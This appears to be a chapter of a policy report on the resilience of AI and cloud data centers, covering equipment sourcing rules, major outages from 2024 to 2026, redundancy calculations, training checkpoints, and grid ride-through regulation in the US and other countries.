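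The energy industry's main objection is that country of origin is not enough to judge how dangerous equipment is. *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reports that companies support the order's aim but want restrictions based on what equipment does and can do. Bonner's sources also want DOE to judge technical risk, and many commenters asked DOE to build on existing grid security standards. Even SAFE, an energy security group that calls the order overdue, wants a "targeted, and risk-based process".

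Most of the known flaws in AI hardware are in American products, which supports this objection. A transformer with no electronics is also of little use in a remote attack, wherever it was built, though its maker could still refuse to supply spare parts.

Supporters of rules based on who controls a supplier argue that testing equipment today cannot show what its maker will put in next year's firmware update. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and a company can hardly promise a foreign customer that it will refuse. Supporters say laboratory tests cannot measure that risk, so governments have to judge it by who controls the company.

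This is a good argument for rules based on who controls a supplier, but a much weaker one for rules based on where its factory is. A Chinese state agency can put more pressure on a Chinese company with a plant in Mexico than on an American company with a plant in China, although people at the Chinese plant could still tamper with the boards. The executive order comes closer to this reasoning than the other US rules because it considers software, maintenance and remote access as well as the factory.

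Regulators could then use evidence about the product to decide the cases in between. The FCC has proposed that makers submit hardware and software parts lists when they apply for authorization, and comments on the proposal closed in September 2026. These lists would help the FCC enforce the component rule, but a maker that hid a radio in an inverter would presumably also leave the radio off the list.

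Since May 2025, Lithuania has required new solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts to block remote control from countries it considers a threat, including China. Owners may still buy Chinese inverters, but they need a barrier between the inverter and its manufacturer. This addresses the danger shown by the Deye incident at a lower cost than replacing the equipment. An undocumented cellular radio would bypass the barrier, so owners would still need someone to open a few of the inverters and check for one.

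## What has knocked large data centers offline?

Sourcing rules would not have prevented any of the best-documented large outages since 2024. The causes were drones, a battery fire, undrained cooling towers, and a software bug. This evidence all comes from ordinary data centers and general cloud sites. *Annual outage analysis 2026*, by Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) of the Uptime Institute, leaves large AI training sites for later research because most have only recently started operating. The institute is a company that certifies data centers and advises their owners.

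An outage at an AI training site wastes computing time, but the public might never notice. The training job restarts from its last checkpoint, so with hourly checkpoints a sudden power failure destroys half an hour of work on average. For 100,000 accelerators at an assumed cost of $2 an hour each, that is a loss of $100,000, plus $200,000 for every hour they sit idle afterward. An outage at a site that runs a chatbot is more like one at an ordinary cloud data center, because users notice within minutes.

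### Drone strikes in the Gulf

Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers with their own power and cooling. A program with copies running in two zones should survive the loss of either. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had three zones in the United Arab Emirates when Iranian drones hit two of its buildings there on March 1, 2026. Another drone came down near an AWS building in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites Uptime's view that the strikes were the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider.

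The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from firefighting caused further damage. Backup generators can't keep a site running while firefighters need the electricity off. At one UAE site, the fire department shut off the power, including the generators, according to an AWS statement quoted by 404 Media.

Two of the three UAE zones were badly impaired. The third kept running, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the other two, as a copy of AWS's statement in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* shows. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the usual recovery plans failed because two zones were lost at once, and that customers are responsible for backups outside the region. Kahn (2026) reported that banks and payment services were among those affected. *AWS 'Unable To Restore'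 Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

In April the Bahrain region lost a second zone and went completely offline. MongoDB, which runs databases on AWS, told customers in a notice, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), that their Bahrain workloads could not be changed, moved, backed up or restored. Customers who had not already copied their data out probably no longer could.

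On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). AWS wrote that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its redundancy could withstand. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. AWS said most customers had already moved to other regions but gave no number.

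### The Daejeon fire

South Korea's National Information Resources Service runs computers for the country's ministries. On the evening of September 26, 2025, workers at its Daejeon center were moving lithium-ion batteries from the UPS when one went into thermal runaway, a reaction in which a cell heats itself until it burns. The fire directly damaged 96 of the center's 647 government systems, according to Lee (2025), in *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze*. The other systems also went offline.

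Few of the systems had standby equipment. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, using figures from a lawmaker's office, reports that 28 of the 647 had a standby server and 19 had standby storage. None of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server.

The worst loss was G-Drive, an online storage system for officials' working documents. The government had advised officials since 2018 to save their files there instead of on their own computers. About 191,000 of them had accounts. G-Drive held 858 terabytes and had no backup, so the government judged it hard to recover, according to The Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery*. That much data fits on 43 ordinary 20-terabyte disks.

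w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) reported that almost four weeks after the fire, about 450 services were running again, out of a total the government had revised to 709. By then police had booked five people for professional negligence. BEST Magazine had earlier listed four suspects, one of them an employee of the center and the other three from companies involved in moving the batteries.

### The cooling failure that stopped futures trading

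CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, runs its markets from a CyrusOne data center in Aurora, Illinois. At 9:41 p.m. Eastern time on Thanksgiving, November 27, 2025, CME told clients that it had halted trading (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025). The halt lasted more than ten hours and affected futures on stocks, bonds, currencies and commodities worldwide.

CyrusOne said the CME outage happened because its staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, which overloaded the cooling system, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) cites a confidential review showing that CyrusOne first warned clients at 4:19 a.m. Central time, more than 16 hours before CME announced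 the halt.

CME had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it because early information suggested the outage would be short. CyrusOne later installed extra cooling capacity, according to Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025). The extra capacity should help if a chiller breaks down, but much less if staff skip the same step on every unit.

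An AI site would have less time to react, because a rack of current AI servers can draw about ten times as much power as a typical rack in an ordinary data center and so give off about ten times as much heat.

### A software failure that no generator could fix

The AWS outage of October 2025 began in Northern Virginia with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the directory that computers use to find each other's addresses. One program, the planner, writes lists of working addresses, called plans. Another program, the enactor, puts the plans into the directory. Three copies of the enactor run in three different zones, so that the loss of one does no harm. On the night of October 19, two copies interfered with each other:

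1. The first enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. The second enactor put a much newer plan into the directory and started deleting old plans.
3. The first enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second enactor deleted that old plan, and with it every address in DynamoDB's main entry for the region.

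The automation could not repair the empty entry, so engineers fixed it by hand. They had restored the directory by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, a little over two and a half hours after the failure, but the outage lasted almost 12 more hours.

The delay came from the systems that depended on DynamoDB. One of them manages the physical servers and has to renew its connection to each server regularly. Many of these connections expired during the outage. When the system tried to renew them all at once, the attempts took so long that they timed out before finishing. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, network settings for new servers were delayed, and automatic health checks took working equipment out of service because it appeared faulty.

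Servers that were already running stayed up, but for hours customers could not start new ones. PPC Land counts 142 affected AWS services. Users lost access to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Venmo and Snapchat, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). A fault in another company's database can cut off an AI company's customers even when its own accelerators are working.

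AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix the bug. It also promised to test the recovery of its server management system and to limit how much equipment a health check can remove.

### Cut cables

On September 6, 2025, damage to several undersea cables in the Red Sea near Jeddah slowed internet traffic between Europe, the Middle East and Asia. Microsoft warned customers of its Azure cloud to expect delays on routes through the Middle East and rerouted the traffic, but its data centers stayed up. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry group, thought commercial shipping was probably the cause, and outside analysts suspected a dragged anchor.

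Spare routes turned a possible outage into a slowdown. Even a slowdown could be expensive for a company that trains one model across several sites, because accelerators at one site would have to wait for model updates from another.

Broken fiber is becoming a more prominent cause of outages in Uptime's records. Donnellan and colleagues collected 122 publicly reported outages in 2025, and damage to outside cables was the leading cause, at more than twice its long-term average. These outages also tend to last longer because someone has to find and repair the break, which often involves several companies.

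### When data centers endanger the grid

Data centers can also cause trouble for the grid by protecting themselves. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* examines an event in Northern Virginia on July 10, 2024.

A lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line. Automatic equipment at both ends disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault persisted, and each attempt briefly reduced the voltage in the surrounding area to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

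| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first dip | Duration in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 |

A UPS can easily cover dips this short. But the controls at some data centers also count the dips and, after a set number, typically three within a minute, move the whole building to backup power, where it stays until staff switch it back by hand. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of load left the grid and did not return for hours. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of load in total, all of it from data centers, and the utility's equipment had disconnected none of it.

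The outcome depended on how many dips the counters required before the buildings disconnected. If they had required four, the buildings would have disconnected about five seconds later. If they had required five, the buildings would have stayed connected, because no 60-second period contained more than four dips.

When so much demand disappears, the grid has too much power, and frequency and voltage rise. In 2024 the frequency reached 60.047 hertz, up from the normal 60, and the voltage rose to 7 percent above normal. Operators brought the voltage down without serious trouble. NERC was worried because planners had prepared for the loss of large power plants, but not for the simultaneous loss of large customers. It also warned that thousands of megawatts of demand returning at once could be a problem.

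A larger event followed on July 22, 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reported that a mechanical failure had taken another 230 kV line out of service. First, 2,970 MW of data center load disconnected, which raised the voltage, and the disturbance caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a net loss of about 3,800 MW. It was the largest event of this kind in PJM's history, more than twice the size of the 2024 event and a similar one in February 2025.

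PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes and saw no significant effect on reliability. The second wave is still alarming because it shows that data centers disconnecting from the grid can cause others to disconnect. Six days before this event, federal regulators had ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for such loads.

Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at AWS, points out in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that each building's own records would show the transfer as a success. In Savalia's view, no individual setting was wrong, but nobody had coordinated the settings with each other or with the utility's reconnection attempts. An owner judged only by whether the servers stayed on has little reason to change the settings.

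### What the outage surveys can show

*Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest figures. Uptime surveyed data center owners and operators online in April and May 2026, and 801 answered at least one question. Of the 715 who answered the question about outages, 47 percent had had an outage with noticeable impact in the past three years, compared with 74 percent in 2020. One in ten of those affected rated their worst outage as serious or severe.

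Of those asked about the main cause of their most recent such outage, 56 percent named power, but only 85 people answered. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 45 to 67 percent, so the rise from 45 percent in 2025 may be chance. Uptime also considers the 2025 figure unusually low. Uptime does not count a grid failure as a cause, because it expects a data center's own equipment to keep it running when the grid fails.

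The respondents chose to take part, so they were not a random sample. Operators that had an embarrassing outage may have been less likely to answer, or more likely. The answers are anonymous, so nobody can check them against records. The survey also gives a company's small computer hall the same weight as a gigawatt campus. It therefore cannot give an outage rate for all data centers, let alone for AI sites.

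The downward trend may also reflect a changing sample. Newer, larger and better-run data centers make up more of it each year, so the average could improve even if no individual data center became more reliable. Uptime's count of publicly reported outages misses failures that never reach the news. A training site could lose a week of work without the loss appearing in either source.

### Causes that recur

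The same few weaknesses appear in most of these cases, often together.

| Event | Shared location | Backup | Control software | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf strikes | Zones within reach of one attack | Other zones hit too | No known role | No known role |
| Daejeon fire | Batteries near the servers | Missing for most systems | No known role | Suspected by police |
| CME halt | One building for the main market | Second site not used | No known role | Procedure not followed |
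| AWS outage | Many services relied on one region | Spare copies took part in the failure | Main cause | Bug missed in design and testing |
| Virginia load losses | Many sites on one part of the grid | Worked, but disconnected too readily | Dip counters in 2024 | Settings never coordinated |

Shared location does so much damage because a single cause can disable both a zone and its backup. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of two zones fails on one day in 1,000. Both will fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years if their failures are independent, but about once in 250 years if one failure in 100 has a cause that affects both zones. Placing zones farther apart helps only if their software is also separate. During the AWS outage, some customers in every region could not run queries on Redshift, an AWS database, because it checked their logins in Northern Virginia.

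Backup equipment often fails when the site needs it. In a separate Uptime survey from early 2026, 129 respondents who had suffered significant power-related outages were asked to name up to three common causes. UPS failures were named by 39 percent, failures of the switches that transfer a building between power supplies by 34 percent, and generator failures by 28 percent. Donnellan and colleagues add that shortages have led some owners to buy used equipment or substitutes from suppliers with no track record in data centers, and that these purchases are believed to have contributed to several failures. A sourcing ban that worsens these shortages could therefore make sites less reliable.

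Control software can spread one mistake across many machines faster than staff can react. The dip counters were simpler than the AWS automation, but they had similar settings in many buildings, so they all acted together.

Human error is the hardest cause to measure. In the early 2026 survey, 92 percent of 220 respondents said it had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages. But the category can include almost any failure, because people designed, installed or maintained everything that broke. The most common form of human error was staff not following procedures, as at Aurora. In the annual survey, 89 percent of those with an outage said better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. In 2026, 53 percent of operators had trouble finding qualified staff, up from 46 percent a year earlier, and the new AI campuses are competing for the same people.

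## How much redundancy in power and networks is enough, and who can require it?

The right amount of backup depends on what a site does. A site that only trains models can lose power for a few hours a year with little harm, because the job restarts from its last checkpoint. A site that answers users' requests needs a second power supply and a second network route, and each should share as little as possible with the first. No U.S. federal rule requires private owners to install backup power for their computers. The new American rules protect the grid by governing what large sites do when the voltage drops or power runs short.

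### What spare equipment buys

Suppose a building needs ten generators, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing to start (an assumed figure).

| Layout | Generators | Chance of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| N: only what the building needs | 10 | 9.6% |
| N+1: one spare | 11 | 0.5% |
| 2N: a complete second set | 20 | 0.1% |

The 2N row assumes that each tenth of the building has its own pair of generators, so a shortfall occurs only if both generators in a pair fail. The first spare removes most of the risk, and the next nine remove little more. But the eleven generators in an N+1 layout often feed one switchboard, and a fault there cuts off all of them. The main advantage of 2N is that it duplicates the switchboard and cables too. It also leaves a margin during repairs, whereas an N+1 building with one generator under repair has no spare.

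### Tiers, ratings and classes

Data center standards sort these layouts into four levels, the best known being the Uptime Institute's tiers. Tier I has a single path for power and cooling and only the equipment it needs, and Tier II adds spare units. In Tier III, staff can take any unit or path out of service for planned work while the computers keep running. In Tier IV, the computers also keep running after any single unplanned failure, without anyone stepping in. Every tier requires on-site generators with at least 12 hours of fuel.

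Uptime defines its tiers by what a building can withstand and leaves the layout to the designer, though sellers often equate Tier III with N+1 and Tier IV with 2N. Uptime dropped availability figures from its standard in 2009, but sellers still quote 99.982 percent for Tier III.

TIA-942 has four ratings and covers more of the building, including its network connections. ISO/IEC 22237, an international standard based on the European EN 50600, has four availability classes and separate parts for power, cooling and cabling. The owner picks a class after working out what an outage would cost. All these standards have broadly similar power and cooling requirements. The network column below follows the 2005 edition of TIA-942.

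| Level | Power and cooling | Network routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough equipment, one path | One route |
| 2 | Spare units, one path | A second cable entrance |
| 3 | Several paths, and staff can service any part without a shutdown | Two carriers, with cables at least 20 meters apart all the way |
| 4 | Any single failure leaves the computers running | The same, plus automatic backup for the network equipment |

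Only Uptime certifies its own tiers. It issues separate certificates for the design documents, the finished building and how staff run it. An owner with only the design certificate can truthfully advertise a Tier III design even if Uptime never tested the building. TIA licenses outside auditors to certify its ratings. ISO does not issue certificates, so a buyer who sees an ISO/IEC 22237 certificate should ask who issued it.

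### Why separation matters more than a third feed

A power feed that is available 99.9 percent of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year (0.001 × 8,760 hours). If a site has two such feeds and they fail independently, both are down at the same time for 0.001 × 0.001 of the year, or about half a minute.

Real feeds often share a substation, a cable route or the same control software. If a share b of each feed's failures also disables the other, the part of the year with no power is about

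b × 0.001 + ((1 − b) × 0.001)²

When b is 5 percent, this comes to about 27 minutes a year, nearly all of it from the first term.

| Feeds | Share of failures that hit all feeds | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| One | | 8.8 hours |
| Two | 0% | 32 seconds |
| Two | 5% | 27 minutes |
| Three | 5% | 26 minutes |
| Two | 1% | 6 minutes |

A third power feed prevents about half a minute of downtime if the failures that disable both existing feeds also disable the third. Moving one of the existing feeds to a different substation may prevent much more.

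The yearly average can also mislead. If a feed's 8.8 hours of yearly downtime come in a single failure, an average of 27 minutes a year means an outage of almost nine hours every 20 years. An owner can run the site for a decade without an outage and wrongly conclude that the feeds are independent. Nobody can measure b for a single site in a reasonable time, so it is more useful to list everything the two feeds share and then eliminate those shared dependencies where possible.

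### Two fibers in one trench

The same calculation applies to network routes. Suppose a site has two fiber routes of 100 kilometers each, and an excavator is equally likely to cut them at any point. If they share a trench for 5 kilometers, about 5 percent of the cuts on each route will sever both. If each route is available 99.9 percent of the time, the site will then be offline for about 27 minutes a year on average. If the routes share only 1 kilometer, it will be offline for about 6 minutes.

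Buying from two carriers doesn't guarantee separate routes, because carriers lease fiber from each other and often use the same bridges and ducts. The buyer needs maps of the physical cables and a contract that bars the carriers from moving the circuits without notice. The cables are most likely to share a route on the last stretch, where they enter the campus. That stretch is also the cheapest to fix, because the owner controls the land.

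### What a training job can do without

Saving checkpoints takes time away from training, but saving them less often means losing more work at each failure. In 1974 the computer scientist John Young published a simple rule for choosing the best interval between checkpoints.

Let S be the time to save, M the average time between failures and T the interval between saves. The job spends about S/T of its time saving. Each failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs T/(2M) of the time. The sum is smallest when

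T = √(2 × S × M)

If a save takes 2 minutes and something fails every 3 hours, the interval between saves, T, is √(2 × 2 × 180), or about 27 minutes. The job then loses about 7.5 percent of its time to saving and another 7.5 percent to repeated work, 15 percent in all, not counting restart time.

These numbers resemble Meta's experience with its Llama 3 model in 2024. In 54 days of training on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Most came from GPUs and other hardware in the servers. Meta still reported more than 90 percent useful training time. By Young's rule, that is possible only if each save delays the job by less than a minute.

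Later systems did better. In 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reported that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97 percent of its time on useful work. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes a system that keeps training on the remaining chips when a group of them fails, so an interruption delays training by seconds instead of more than ten minutes. Larger jobs need such methods because, at Llama 3's failure rate per chip, a job on 100,000 accelerators would fail every half hour. If each save took 2 minutes, the job would lose more than a third of its time.

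Grid outages are a minor problem compared with these losses. A single feed with 99.9 percent availability is down for 0.1 percent of the year. For 100,000 accelerators at an assumed $2 an hour each, that idle time costs about $1.75 million. Generators for the site, at an assumed $90 million, would take about 50 years to pay for themselves in saved training time, or about five years if the grid connection were available only 99 percent of the time.

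A hospital or bank that relies on a model cannot wait for the power to return, so the model's provider needs either a well-protected site or enough spare accelerators elsewhere to take over. Two sites that can each carry all the traffic need twice as many accelerators as a single site. Three sites that can each carry half the traffic need 50 percent more than a single site, and any one of them can fail without interrupting service. Spare sites protect against fires and floods, which even a Tier IV building might not survive, but not against a software fault that affects every site. An owner that both trains and serves models can also limit UPS units and generators to the halls that serve users.

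### Sites that leave out the backup

Some owners have already cut back on redundancy. Microsoft's Scott Guthrie wrote in November 2025 that the company's new AI site in Atlanta could forgo on-site generation, UPS systems and double power paths for its GPUs because the local grid was so reliable. He put availability at 99.99 percent, or 53 minutes of downtime a year, for the price of 99.9 percent availability.

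Other owners have accepted less redundancy mainly for speed. In July 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Meta was putting GPUs into tent-like structures, without diesel generators, to get them running sooner. xAI began running its Memphis site in 2024 partly on mobile gas turbines, before the full grid connection was ready.

For training, this is a reasonable trade, since a one-month delay loses far more computing time than years of grid failures. But the choice may be hard to reverse if the owner later uses the same halls to serve customers. Leaving out the UPS also makes the servers more sensitive to grid disturbances. Under a common industry guideline, computer equipment should tolerate a complete loss of voltage for 20 milliseconds. The voltage dips in Virginia in July 2024 lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, so servers without batteries or other storage would probably have shut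 down at the first one.

### Staying connected when the voltage drops

After a grid fault, a data center's owner is safest switching to backup power and staying on it until the danger has passed. Henry notes in *Large Load Risk* that this can destabilize the grid for everyone else. After the July 2026 event in Virginia, PJM quoted its Operating Committee chair, Emanuel Bernabeu, as saying of data centers, "we feel they are disconnecting too early".

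Grid operators want large sites to "ride through" such faults, meaning that they stay connected and return quickly to normal consumption. Egan and Choi (2026), in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*, set out PJM's proposal of September 2026:

- During a moderate drop in voltage, the site may reduce its power in proportion to the drop.
- During a deep drop, it may reduce its power as far as necessary. If the voltage falls below 35 percent of normal, the cooling equipment may disconnect.
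- Once the voltage is back between 90 and 110 percent of normal, the site has two seconds to return to more than 90 percent of its earlier power.
- While the voltage is low, the site's current may not exceed 150 percent of its normal maximum.

The last limit is needed because many power supplies draw more current when the voltage falls, to keep their power constant. At half the normal voltage they would need twice the current, which would pull the voltage down further. With the limit, a fully loaded site can keep its full power only until the voltage falls to about two thirds of normal.

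The proposal still lets owners protect their servers. A UPS can run the servers on its batteries through a deep voltage drop and then return them to the grid without interrupting them. But the owner could no longer choose to keep them off the grid afterward. Many UPS units also return to the grid gradually, over ten seconds or more, to avoid overloading a generator. Owners of these units would have to change the settings, and some might have to change the equipment.

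Egan and Choi compare the versions that other grid operators and utilities have written. ERCOT runs the grid in most of Texas, and MISO in much of the Midwest. Dominion and AEP are utilities in PJM's area.

| Source | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | Return to 90% of earlier power within two seconds | In force since August 1, 2026, with exemptions |
| PJM | The same | Proposal |
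| MISO | Return to 90% within one second | Draft in September 2026 |
| Dominion | Ride through at least six reconnection attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each | The utility's own requirement |
| AEP | Ride through at least two voltage excursions in a row | The utility's own requirement |

The 2024 event in Virginia involved six dips. A site could have met AEP's minimum of two and still had controls that disconnected it at the third dip. Dominion's minimum of six would have covered the whole event. PJM's curve describes how to behave during a single dip, so it would also need a rule about repeated dips to prevent a similar event.

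Bernabeu told the committee that wind and solar inverters used to disconnect during minor disturbances for similar reasons. PJM and its members agreed on voluntary guidelines for these inverters in 2019.

### Who has authority over an American site

A utility can put ride-through terms into the contract that connects a site to the grid. A broader requirement raises the question of who may regulate an electricity customer. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees transmission between states, while the states generally regulate retail sales.

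In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider national reforms for connecting large loads. According to Steptoe's *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads*, many in the industry expected a nationwide rule. On June 18, 2026, FERC instead issued separate orders to six regional grid operators, which avoided a dispute over the extent of its authority. According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, each order preliminarily finds that the operator's terms appear unjust or unreasonable. The operator must defend them or say how it would change them.

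In its order to PJM, FERC asks, among other things, whether PJM needs requirements for ride-through and for how fast sites may reconnect. Linklaters' *FERC Orders Data Center Integration Reforms* notes that the orders impose nothing on utilities outside the regional operators' territory, including those in much of the Southeast and West.

The operators filed their proposals on November 16, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible loads, cost transparency and rules for customers who bring their own generating capacity.

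NERC's reliability standards have a wider reach because they apply to the high-voltage grid across the country, including Texas, but they have never applied to data centers. On July 16, 2026, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file the first standards for data centers by December 31. The drafts passed NERC's final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*), and NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's standards are not binding until FERC approves them.

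The October version of NERC's criteria covers computing sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). The May draft had set lower thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kilovolts. The change exempts many smaller data centers, though several of them can share one part of the grid and disconnect at the same time.

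Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, summarizes the drafts as they stood in August:

- The first standard makes owners give grid planners the data for computer models of the site, including the settings that make it disconnect and reconnect. Owners must update the data at least every 13 months.
- The second makes owners supply operating data and follow the grid operator's instructions. Operators of sites must keep a working line of communication with the grid's control room.
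- The third requires equipment that records what happens during a fault, and a process for setting the site's protective devices.

Under these draft standards, planners would have known before July 2024 that many Virginia data centers were set to switch to backup power after three voltage disturbances, but the owners would not have had to change that setting. According to PJM's account of the July 2026 event, this first phase leaves out minimum ride-through requirements, which NERC is likely to add in 2027. FERC has told NERC to submit a plan for the next phase by March 1, 2027.

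The drafts also name both a site's owner and its operator, which helps when they are different companies. But if a cloud company leases a building, the landlord may control the UPS settings while the tenant controls how fast the servers return to full power, and both affect whether the site rides through a grid disturbance.

### Texas goes first

Texas already has a binding ride-through rule. The state's Public Utility Commission approved it on July 9, 2026, effective August 1, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). Exempt sites include those that were operating by November 14, 2025, or had signed a connection agreement before then. The part of the rule covering drops to between 50 and 80 percent of normal voltage applies in full only after January 1, 2028. ERCOT's *Trending Topic Ride Through* (2026) warns that exempt sites may sometimes have to use less power if they can't meet the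 requirements.

A Texas PUC staff member considered it indisputable that voltage and frequency swings create reliability concerns, which grow with each large computing site that connects to the grid (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*).

The industry supports the aim more than the method. Data Center Coalition's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) opposed quick adoption and called for engineers from both sides to work out a solution first. ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) rejects the legal objections that ERCOT lacks authority to set reliability rules for customers and that the rule is unlawfully retroactive. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reported in July that opponents might sue.

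The objection about authority is stronger than it may look, because the dispute is over which body writes the rule. The coalition told E&E News that the commission was better placed than ERCOT to write it. If a court agreed, the commission could presumably adopt much the same rule itself, but that would take time, and more sites connect each month.

PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) would also treat projects under way more leniently, with a separate transition category for sites that had started a connection study or signed an agreement before November 1, 2026. Such exemptions are fair to owners who bought equipment under the old rules. But the sites that disconnected in July all predate the cutoff, so the danger they pose will remain until they change their settings or PJM applies the rule to them.

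### Switching off on command

When power runs short, the grid operator needs large sites to disconnect on request, the opposite of ride-through. Under Texas Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, utilities can cut off non-critical loads in an emergency if those loads connected at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. The law also sets up a voluntary program in which sites of 75 MW or more reduce their load or switch to backup generation at the utility's request, according to Utility Dive.

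The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* goes further for customers with backup generators. Once ERCOT has used almost all the services it can buy on the market, it can have the utility order those customers to run their generators or reduce their load. Applicants for a connection must therefore disclose whether their on-site backup could cover at least half of their demand.

The law does not require anyone to own generators, but it makes them more valuable, because a site with generators can keep working through a shortage instead of having to stop. For a training job, advance notice matters more than generators, because a few minutes' warning is enough to save a checkpoint and shut down with almost no lost work.

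PJM tried something similar without a state law behind it, proposing to curtail large loads that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026 because it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). A state legislature can evidently impose such a duty more easily than a regional grid operator.

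### What other governments demand

Governments elsewhere have concentrated more on keeping the data center itself running.

South Korea tightened its law after a battery fire in October 2022 disabled KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. Since July 2023, large data center operators and online services have had to prepare disaster-management plans under government supervision. One threshold for data centers is 40 MW of electrical capacity. The law covers private companies, so it did not apply to the government data center in Daejeon that burned in 2025. After that fire, the government promised to do roughly what it had been asking of Kakao and duplicate its own most important systems.

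In Australia, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 and the rules made under it in 2023 require owners of critical data storage or processing assets to have a written risk-management program. The program must cover cyberattacks, staff, suppliers, physical security and natural hazards, and the company's board must approve a yearly report on it. The owner must reduce serious risks as far as is reasonably practicable, but the rules don't specify how many generators or hours of fuel a site needs. The definition of these assets mainly covers sites that hold data for governments or other critical infrastructure, so a site that only trains its owner's models may fall outside it.

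Singapore's February 2025 guidelines for cloud services and data centers are voluntary. A year earlier, the government had announced that it would propose a Digital Infrastructure Act with binding duties. Its financial regulator already requires banks to limit unplanned downtime of critical systems to four hours in any 12 months. A bank that relies on an outside data center has to obtain that reliability by contract.

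The European Union's main law on this is the NIS2 Directive of 2022, which covers companies that provide data center or cloud services. A 2024 implementing regulation requires them to protect their sites against failures of power, cooling and telecommunications and to test those protections, but it only requires them to consider redundancy where appropriate. A related directive on the resilience of critical entities leaves digital infrastructure mostly to NIS2. NIS2 does not count a data center that a company owns and uses for its own purposes as a data center service. An AI company that builds and uses its own training site could therefore avoid the data center duties, though a cloud company that rents out the same building could not.

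### Requiring equipment, outcomes or tests

A government can tell an owner what to install, what result to achieve or what test to pass.

Rules about equipment are easy to check, because an inspector can count generators before the site opens. But an N+1 rule for every AI site would make owners of training sites buy generators they hardly need and worsen the equipment shortage. It also wouldn't address the shared failures that cause most of the downtime in a site with two feeds. Lawmakers who still want an equipment rule would do better to require separate routes and separate rooms for batteries than a third generator or feed.

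Outcome rules, such as Singapore's four-hour rule and ERCOT's two-second rule, let the owner choose the method. They work well for ride-through because grid faults are frequent and recorders show within seconds whether a site complied. They work poorly for large outages because these are rare. A site that averages one outage a year still has a 37 percent chance of having none in a given year, and a site that averages one every 20 years has a 95 percent chance. A regulator that relies on outcomes may therefore not learn that a site is inadequate until a disaster happens.

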